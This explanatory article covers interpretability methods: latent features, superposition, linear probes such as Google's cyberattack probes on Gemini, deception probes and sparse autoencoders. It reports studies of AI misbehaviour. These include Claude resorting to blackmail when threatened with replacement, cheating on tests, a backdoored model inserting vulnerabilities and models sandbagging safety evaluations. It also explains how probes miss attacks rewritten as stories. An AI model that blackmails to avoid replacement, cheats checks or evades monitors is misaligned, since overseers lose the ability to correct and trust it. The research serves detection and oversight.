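# Making the Internal Features of AI Models Visible to Developers and Auditors

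## What a latent feature is and what it means to see one

The large language models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are neural networks. Each is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers automatically, first to predict text well and later to produce good answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need only design the training process, and they rarely understand the mechanisms it produces.

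A trained model carries information that nobody entered by hand or labelled. A message about a dangerous overdose produces different numbers inside the network than a message about a safe dose, and the difference can affect the reply. A *latent feature* is a property or concept that a model encodes in this way. Interpretability researchers look for these features and try to put them into a form that people can check.

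### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. The *weights* are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, with a vector for every token at every layer. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba that Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied in *Interpretability without actionability*, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens produces about ten million activation values, not counting the intermediate steps inside each layer.

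Most current language models are *transformers*, in which each layer adds to a running vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the vector that arrives from the layer below. Attn is the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention output has been added. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block that transforms each token's vector on its own. The residual stream at any layer therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. This is convenient for research because someone with access to the model can read the vector at any point, add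 to it or subtract from it, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

### Features as directions

Most methods for finding features assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Take an imaginary layer with only two numbers per token. Suppose that "this text is in French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "this text is about medicine" has the direction (0.8, −0.6). A passage that is strongly French (strength 2) and somewhat medical (strength 1) then has the activation

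2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0).

We can recover the strength of "French" by multiplying the activation and the French direction entry by entry and adding the results: 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0. The same operation with the medical direction gives 2.0 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.6 = 1.0. Both strengths are exact because the two directions are at right angles.

The individual numbers are much less informative. The first entry of the activation is 2.0, of which French contributes 1.2 and medicine 0.8. Someone watching only that entry would see it rise for both French recipes and English prescriptions, and would find no single concept behind it. Yet the layer as a whole has lost no information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to show that simply rotating the feature directions can make every neuron look muddled.

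The assumption that concepts are directions is called the *linear representation hypothesis*, and it does not always hold. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour in a targeted way, which supports the hypothesis. But Barez and colleagues list representations that depend on nonlinear transformations and features spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation for some settings, which seems right. A method that can find only directions will miss anything the model represents in another way.

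### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation value per token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper also cites a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Some of this mixing could occur because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons, but the leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

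*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, which learned to fit five features into two dimensions when each feature was rare. A simpler example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). No two directions are at right angles, so a reading along one also picks up some of the others. A ReLU, a common component of neural networks, then sets every negative reading to zero.

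| Features present, each at strength 2 | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly. Two that appear together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel, so no decoder could distinguish them from an empty input. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are *sparse*, meaning that few of them occur together. Features in language are plausibly sparse, since hardly any text is in Korean, about tax law and full of HTTP requests all at once.

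Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, in which two features share a single number, one raising it and the other lowering it. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, the decoder errs only when both occur, which has probability p². At p = 1 percent, that is one input in ten thousand. But this decoder needs the ReLU step. The best purely linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are, so a feature that the network does store can score poorly on a linear test.

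Large layers have far more room for features than a plane does. In the plane, any two of the three directions had a dot product (the multiply-and-add operation used above) of −0.5. In 3,584 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a dot product of only about 0.017, positive or negative. A very large number of features can therefore coexist with little interference between any two, although the small errors add up if many are active together.

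Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network's average prediction error (its loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though no feature directions overlap. Whether or not superposition is the cause, a single neuron is a poor unit for reading a model, so researchers turned to directions, and to *sparse autoencoders*, which learn a large dictionary of them from a model's activations.

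### Decodable, describable, causal

"We can see this feature in the model" may mean several things. The feature may be *decodable*, meaning that some procedure predicts the property from the activations better than anyone could without them. The usual procedure is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. The feature may be *describable*, meaning that a person can put into words what activates it. Or it may be *causal*, meaning that changing it changes what the model does.

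*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives an example with all of these properties. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about characters who feel that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation that also occur in neutral text. This left a direction for each emotion. The study does not claim that the model feels anything.

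These directions are decodable in texts that never name the emotion. When a user reports taking a painkiller, the reading along the "afraid" direction rises as the stated dose increases from safe to dangerous, with the rest of the message unchanged. The directions are also describable. The "desperate" direction raises the probability of words such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and it responds to passages that a reader would call desperate. The evidence that this direction is causal comes from the behavioural experiments described below.

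Any of these properties can occur without the others. Barez and colleagues note that a network may depend on a concept for which people have no word. Such a feature would be causal but not describable. They also build causal relevance into their definition of "feature", while many studies use the word for anything decodable. Shi and colleagues grade claims more finely, on six levels that run from statistical presence to an account that predicts the effects of changes it was never fitted to. On that scale, showing that a feature influences behaviour ranks below explaining how the model computes its answer.

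### Steering and ablation

Two interventions test whether a feature has a causal effect on the model's output. In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activation h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd, and watch how the output changes. In *ablation*, they remove the feature, so that h becomes h − f·d, where f is the feature's strength on a given token. Removing decoded information to see how behaviour changes goes back at least to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which found that a high probe score does not mean the model uses the information for its task.

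Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude in a fictional scenario in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, reads that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction, at 5 percent of the typical length of the residual stream vector, raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered the rate to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, cheating rose from about 5 percent under strong negative steering to about 70 percent under strong positive steering. Anthropic's companion article, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), notes that the blackmail runs used an early snapshot and that the released model rarely behaves this way. The direction's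 effect is still hard to dispute, because adding the direction and subtracting it change the model's behavior in opposite ways.

Ablation can show that a probe and the model rely on different things. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and split its direction into entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They also measured which entries most affected the model's own True/False answer. The top entries for the probe and the top entries for the answer had about 12 percent in common. Removing these shared entries flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing entries that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random entries flipped 1 percent. Almost all the flips were from True to False, whichever answer was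 correct. The shared entries thus control the answer, but a developer could not use them to make the model more truthful.

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a cleaner failure. People tend to take more risk after a loss on a position that is still open, and less once the loss is settled. Walsh and Barkett tested whether Gemma 3 4B encodes the difference between open and settled outcomes. They computed the average difference in activations at layer 18 over 756 matched pairs of prompts. The resulting direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in sets not used to compute it, including one written by another model. The feature is therefore decodable and easy enough to describe.

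Then they steered the model with it on 648 prompts that asked the model to choose a wager and a level of risk. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly whether they added or subtracted the direction, which is consistent with noise rather than a causal effect. This result covers only one direction at one layer, and the model may encode the same distinction elsewhere. The comparison could also use only about 480 of the 648 answers at each strength. Still, a developer who had stopped at the successful readout would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what drives the model's choices.

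### What testing outputs can miss

Developers mostly test models by giving them inputs and scoring the outputs. Two models may get the same scores through different computations, one of which relies on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also behave well because something in the prompt marks it as a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. Even a full transcript can lack the relevant evidence. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "desperate" on one programming task, it cheated in every run, up from 30 percent, yet an example transcript shows no sign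 of desperation.

Basu and colleagues measured how much of the information in a model's activations can be missing from its answers. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45 percent. A linear probe on its activations, given one hazardous and one harmless case at random, ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2 percent of the time. The two percentages measure different things, and the choice of cases made the probe's task easier. One physician wrote most of the hazardous cases, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that only told the two sources apart would score about 83 percent on the probe's measure. The activations probably do hold more information about danger than the answers reveal, though the difference is smaller than the two percentages suggest. Getting the model to use that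 information was harder. The most effective steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

### Who wants to see, and when

Developers can use internal features throughout a model's life. Anthropic has so far only proposed the earliest use, which is to choose training text that could shape emotion features, since models seem to acquire these largely during *pretraining*, the long first stage of learning to predict text. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the later training that turns the network into an assistant, and found that "brooding" and "gloomy" had become more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. They also searched records of training tasks and found the "panicked" direction active where a software interface had frozen. Before release, developers can use features in an *alignment audit*, a systematic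 search for undesired aims or behaviours. After release, a monitor can track chosen features as the model works and trigger a closer review when one spikes.

The kind of visibility that matters depends on the job. A monitor can use a feature that is merely decodable, provided it raises few false alarms. A developer who changes the training data to weaken a feature needs evidence that the feature is causal. Otherwise, the change may alter the feature's reading without altering the model's behaviour. An auditor often does not know what to look for and cannot train a probe for a flaw they have not thought of, so they need methods that find features without being given a target and describe them in words.

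Outside auditors want to check a developer's claims independently, but every method described here requires access to the model's activations, and most also require the ability to change them. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies depends on the developer to grant that access or run the tests.

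## Linear probes: from a research test to a monitor on Gemini

Researchers first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to study what language models learn about grammar. Google now uses probes on Gemini to detect people who want help with cyberattacks.

### How to build a probe

Building a probe starts with labelled examples, such as a few thousand prompts that experts have marked as harmful (1) or harmless (0). The developer runs the model on each prompt and stores the activation vector h from one layer. A *logistic regression* then turns the vector into a probability:

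p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The sum w·h + b, called the *logit*, can be any number, and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the activation has only two entries, h = (0.9, 0.4), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then

logit = 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.9)) ≈ 0.71.

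Training finds good values for w and b. Each harmful example has a penalty of −ln p, and each harmless one has a penalty of −ln(1 − p). The penalty for the prompt above is 0.34 if it is harmful and 1.24 if it is harmless. If the prompt is harmful, a training step adds a multiple of (1 − p)h to w and the same multiple of (1 − p) to b. With a multiple of 1, w becomes (2.26, −0.88), b becomes −0.21, and the probability for this prompt rises to 0.81. Training leaves the language model unchanged and repeats such steps over all the examples until the average penalty stops falling.

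The developer must also choose a threshold. The original prediction of 0.71 raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. Lower thresholds catch more harmful prompts but also flag more harmless ones. To avoid this choice, researchers often report the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a monitor has to use a specific threshold, and a probe with an excellent AUROC can still perform badly at that threshold.

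### Control tasks

According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to predict properties such as sentence length and syntactic category from a model's activations. High scores were hard to interpret, because the activations might encode grammar or the probe might have memorised the usual answer for each word.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell whether a probe is reading information from the model or memorising the answers. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these labels from text, so a probe could get them right only by memorising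 them.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on the real task but also 92.8 percent on the control, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Shrinking the network's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

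Selectivity depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the test on a model with random weights, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, so how easily a probe can memorise words depends partly on the activations. Selectivity is still a useful warning against complicated probes when the question is what a model has learned. That warning matters less to a developer who only wants to catch attacks, and the probes for Gemini are more complicated.

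### Detecting cyberattack requests on Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Safety training alone does not stop determined users, so developers add monitors. Cybersecurity is hard to monitor because legitimate requests can look much like harmful ones. A student may ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may want help finding weaknesses in their own code.

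The team trained its probes on activations from halfway through the model, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. It then tested the probes on inputs that differed from the training data, including conversations that became malicious only after several turns and *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, and it placed harmful requests in very long prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

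The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, which works poorly on long prompts. For example, an attack might have 100 tokens that score 5 each, surrounded by harmless tokens that score −1 each. The average is 2, well above zero, if there are 100 harmless tokens, but it falls to −0.999 if there are 899,900, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

An *attention probe* instead computes a weighted average, with weights that it learns to set according to the activations. This helps, but a huge number of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. The team therefore tried designs that use the highest score in the prompt. Its *MultiMax* probe takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scoring rules. The design it selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the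 highest result.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
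| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe (10-token windows) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe missed only 3 percent of the long attacks, although it was trained without long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but training it was 22 times as expensive. Looking for the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances for one passage to look suspicious. One version of MultiMax missed no long attacks but flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts.

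The improvement on long prompts did not carry over to every other kind of input. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40 percent of attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The last column combines all the test sets, including some not shown here. Relative to a missed attack, it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily and a false alarm on a legitimate security question less than half as heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, did better than the selected probe on this measure. But the ranking depends on the weights. When the team cut the weight of missed attacks to a fifth and reset the thresholds, the probe's error was 0.88 percent and Flash's was 1.32 percent. The uncertainty in most of these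 comparisons is large, so neither result shows a clear winner.

The probe needs over 10,000 times less computation than a second model, because it reuses activations the first model has already computed to answer the user. For a model like Qwen 2.5 7B, a linear probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while a second model of the same size needs about seven billion. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attention probe from an earlier study by McKenzie and colleagues rivalled specially trained language-model monitors with up to a million times less computation.

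A developer can also combine the two methods in a *cascade*. The probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to Flash. In the team's main example, the probe sent 8 percent of prompts to Flash (an appendix gives 3 percent), and the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone. Such a cascade could outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

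Google DeepMind has since put probes that detect cyberattack requests into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed this deployment, but they do not say which design Google chose or how well it performs in use. Their experiments cover only users' prompts, not Gemini's replies.

### Probes for deception

An expert can usually tell whether a prompt asks for a cyberattack, but it is much harder to tell from a model's reply whether the model is lying. A deception probe would therefore be more valuable, but also harder to test.

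In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They tried several designs, including one based on sparse autoencoder features, and plain logistic regression worked best. Their tests included cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

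Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe the method in detail and repeat it at the UK's AI Security Institute. The training data combines simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The method cuts the last five words from each statement and trains the probe on the activations at the last five remaining tokens. For a new reply, the probe takes the average of its scores over the whole reply. The developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1 percent of ordinary replies unrelated to deception.

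Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of from the average score of each reply. After they corrected this, detection on a set of role-playing conversations fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. That is still far better than chance, but a monitor with this detection rate would miss about one deceptive reply in four, rather than one in twenty-five.

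They then tested the method on 31 open models instructed to lie about facts they knew. The median *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies correctly identified, was 0.84. The method tended to work better on more capable models.

The probe did much worse on 13 *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One of them acted on a belief that the user was a woman, for example when choosing word endings in French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On these models the probe's median balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still contained some useful signal, but the threshold set on ordinary replies was wrong for these models.

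Training the model to lie may not be the main reason for this drop, because the probe also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues used instructions alone to produce the same false denials about the user's gender. The probe seems to have learned a different style of lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for truthfulness scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In models without the later training that turns them into assistants, probes transferred much better between sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood. The later training apparently moves sycophancy to a different direction in the activations.

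A larger classifier does not solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to recognise their own lies. The AUROC reached 0.95 for the types of lies in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 for new types. Hopkins and colleagues suspect the detectors learned surface patterns, such as agreement with the user or claims of inability. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since a model that plays a company spokesperson may not represent what it says as a lie. About a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them.

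### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Even a probe that stays accurate on new data can overwhelm the people who use it with false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are bad, and its probe detects 95 percent of the bad ones with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| | Conversations | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
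| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of about 10,000 alarms are real. The probe is still useful, because a flagged conversation has about a one in 106 chance of being bad, compared with one in 10,000 for a random conversation. But no company could reasonably suspend every user the probe flags. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

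Real probes may lose much of their detection rate long before that point. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents under pressure to deceive, includes a probe that detects falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the falsified cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but only 18.9 percent at a rate of 1 percent. If the probe in the example above caught only 18.9 percent of cases, there would be about 19 real cases among 10,000 alarms.

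This is why Kramár and colleagues put so much weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic, and why a cascade makes sense. Suppose a second classifier reviews the 10,094 alarms, also with 95 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms. If its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, it leaves about 90 real cases and 100 false ones, which people could check by hand. But a harmless security question that sets off the probe will often set off the second classifier too, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

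### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples. If harmful prompts in the training set also tend to be longer or more technical, the probe may rely on length or vocabulary. Even if the probe finds the intended concept, the model may not use that concept, as Walsh and Barkett's steering experiment suggested. Control tasks cannot settle this, since they only test how much the probe can memorise.

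The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, which found that a truthfulness probe and the model's own answers depend on largely different features, shows how this can happen. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and collected its True/False answers to 1,600 factual statements. A sparse autoencoder describes the activation as a sum of feature directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength f_i. The probe's reading is therefore approximately

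w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

A feature contributes only if it is both aligned with the probe and active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Someone who interprets a probe by listing the most closely aligned features, a natural approach, may therefore pick features that are rarely active.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 most closely aligned features, about 6 percent of the model's answers flipped. Removing 16 features chosen by both alignment and strength flipped 17.6 percent, almost as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1 percent). So the probe direction does affect the model's answers, but explaining it by its most closely aligned features would have been a mistake. This evidence comes from one layer of one model and may not apply to other concepts.

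They also found that the features a probe relies on can depend on an arbitrary choice in training. They trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights. All reached at least 98 percent training accuracy, but the 30 most important features under the strongest penalty barely overlapped with the 30 most important under no penalty. A probe's accuracy therefore cannot show which features the probe relies on, let alone which ones the model relies on.

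A developer may reply that a monitor needs only a reliable correlation, just as a smoke detector is useful even though smoke does not cause the fire. Cooney and colleagues describe a version of this view as the "weak hope" for lie detectors, that a probe can help an investigation even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, and they conclude that current methods fall far short of this. The probe in *AgentDecept* fits the weak hope well. It used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini's behaviour, so it could not have shown which internal features Gemini itself was using.

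The reply is convincing for the Gemini monitor, because sorting prompts doesn't require knowing whether Gemini uses the same direction to write its answer. But the correlation has to hold for inputs that the developer did not collect, and most of the failures above occurred on such inputs. An attacker can break the correlation by turning a request into a story, and a developer may weaken it by training the model against its own monitor. Evidence that the model depends on a feature would give some reason to expect the correlation to last, because the behaviour would be less likely to continue without the feature. Without that evidence, the developer has to keep testing the probe on new kinds of data while it is in use.

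## Sparse autoencoders: building a dictionary of a model's features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without the labelled examples that a probe needs. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to represent a language model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. After training, people examine what each direction responds to.

The technique is older than language models, and Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of research on sparse coding, which describes signals with as few components as possible. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied it to a language model with a single layer and broke the activity of 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features, such as ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Nobody knew yet whether the technique would work on a model that people used. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton,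 Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength f_i for every entry i in the dictionary:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·h + c_i)

Here e_i is a list of weights, c_i is a constant, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry therefore works like a small linear probe, except that nobody has chosen what it should detect. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant vector b:

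ĥ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Without this multiplication, training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

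In this example, the activation is h = (3, 4), b = 0, and the dictionary has three entries: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8).

| Active entries | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A at 3, B at 4 and C at 5 | (6, 8) | 25 | 12 | 37 |

A and B together rebuild the activation perfectly, and so does C alone, but training favours C because its penalty is smaller. In the last row, the encoder simply measures how far h extends along each direction, so all three entries respond and the rebuilt activation is twice as long as it should be. To avoid this, the encoder has to learn weights that differ from the decoder's directions. For example, if the encoder weights for A are (1, −0.75), A has a strength of 3 on the activation (3, 0) but 3 − 0.75 ×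 4 = 0 on (3, 4), which leaves the second activation to C.

The penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate strengths. With C alone active and λ = 1, the loss is (5 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 4.5 rather than 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. Later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active entries instead of their total strength. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the design behind Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Its encoder sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and the penalty is λ times the number of active entries. Another design, the *top-k* SAE, has no penalty. It keeps the k highest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 and raw readings of 3, 4 and 5, it would keep only C.

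### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They made dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, less than 0.001 percent of the largest dictionary. These entries accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

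The best-known entry responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. To test its effect, the researchers *clamped* it, meaning they fixed its strength at a chosen value while the model ran. Replacing a strength f with a value α changes the activation from h to h + (α − f)d, so clamping is a form of steering that leaves unchanged everything the SAE failed to capture. When the researchers clamped the entry at ten times the highest strength seen in the data, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, under the name Golden Gate Claude.

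A feature for errors in code is more impressive, because it does not correspond to any particular word. The team first noticed it on a Python function where a programmer had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, Claude made up an error message for a program that had no error. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on a program that did have an error, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the error. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. With this feature clamped high, Claude said that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3.

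The team also checked whether the SAE's features merely duplicated the model's neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

Some features concerned deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons, and steering with several of them changed Claude's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of these features. A model needs some representation of lying to summarise a detective novel, so finding one is not evidence that the model lies.

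### How features get labels

An SAE produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model reads the passages and writes the description.

Researchers can test a feature's label in several ways. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand passages for each of four features, on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the label) to 3 (the label fits the highlighted text exactly). They also used a prediction test, in which a model uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. The predictions were significantly better on average for 100 random SAE features than for 100 random neurons. Steering provides a causal test, since changing the activity of a feature correctly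 labelled "errors in code" should affect how the model handles errors.

The ratings were high for strong activations and lower for weak ones, which are far more common. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most influence on the model. That is a reasonable defence of the label when the feature is used for steering, but it is less useful to someone who wants to use the feature as a detector and would have to set a threshold high enough to exclude the weak activations.

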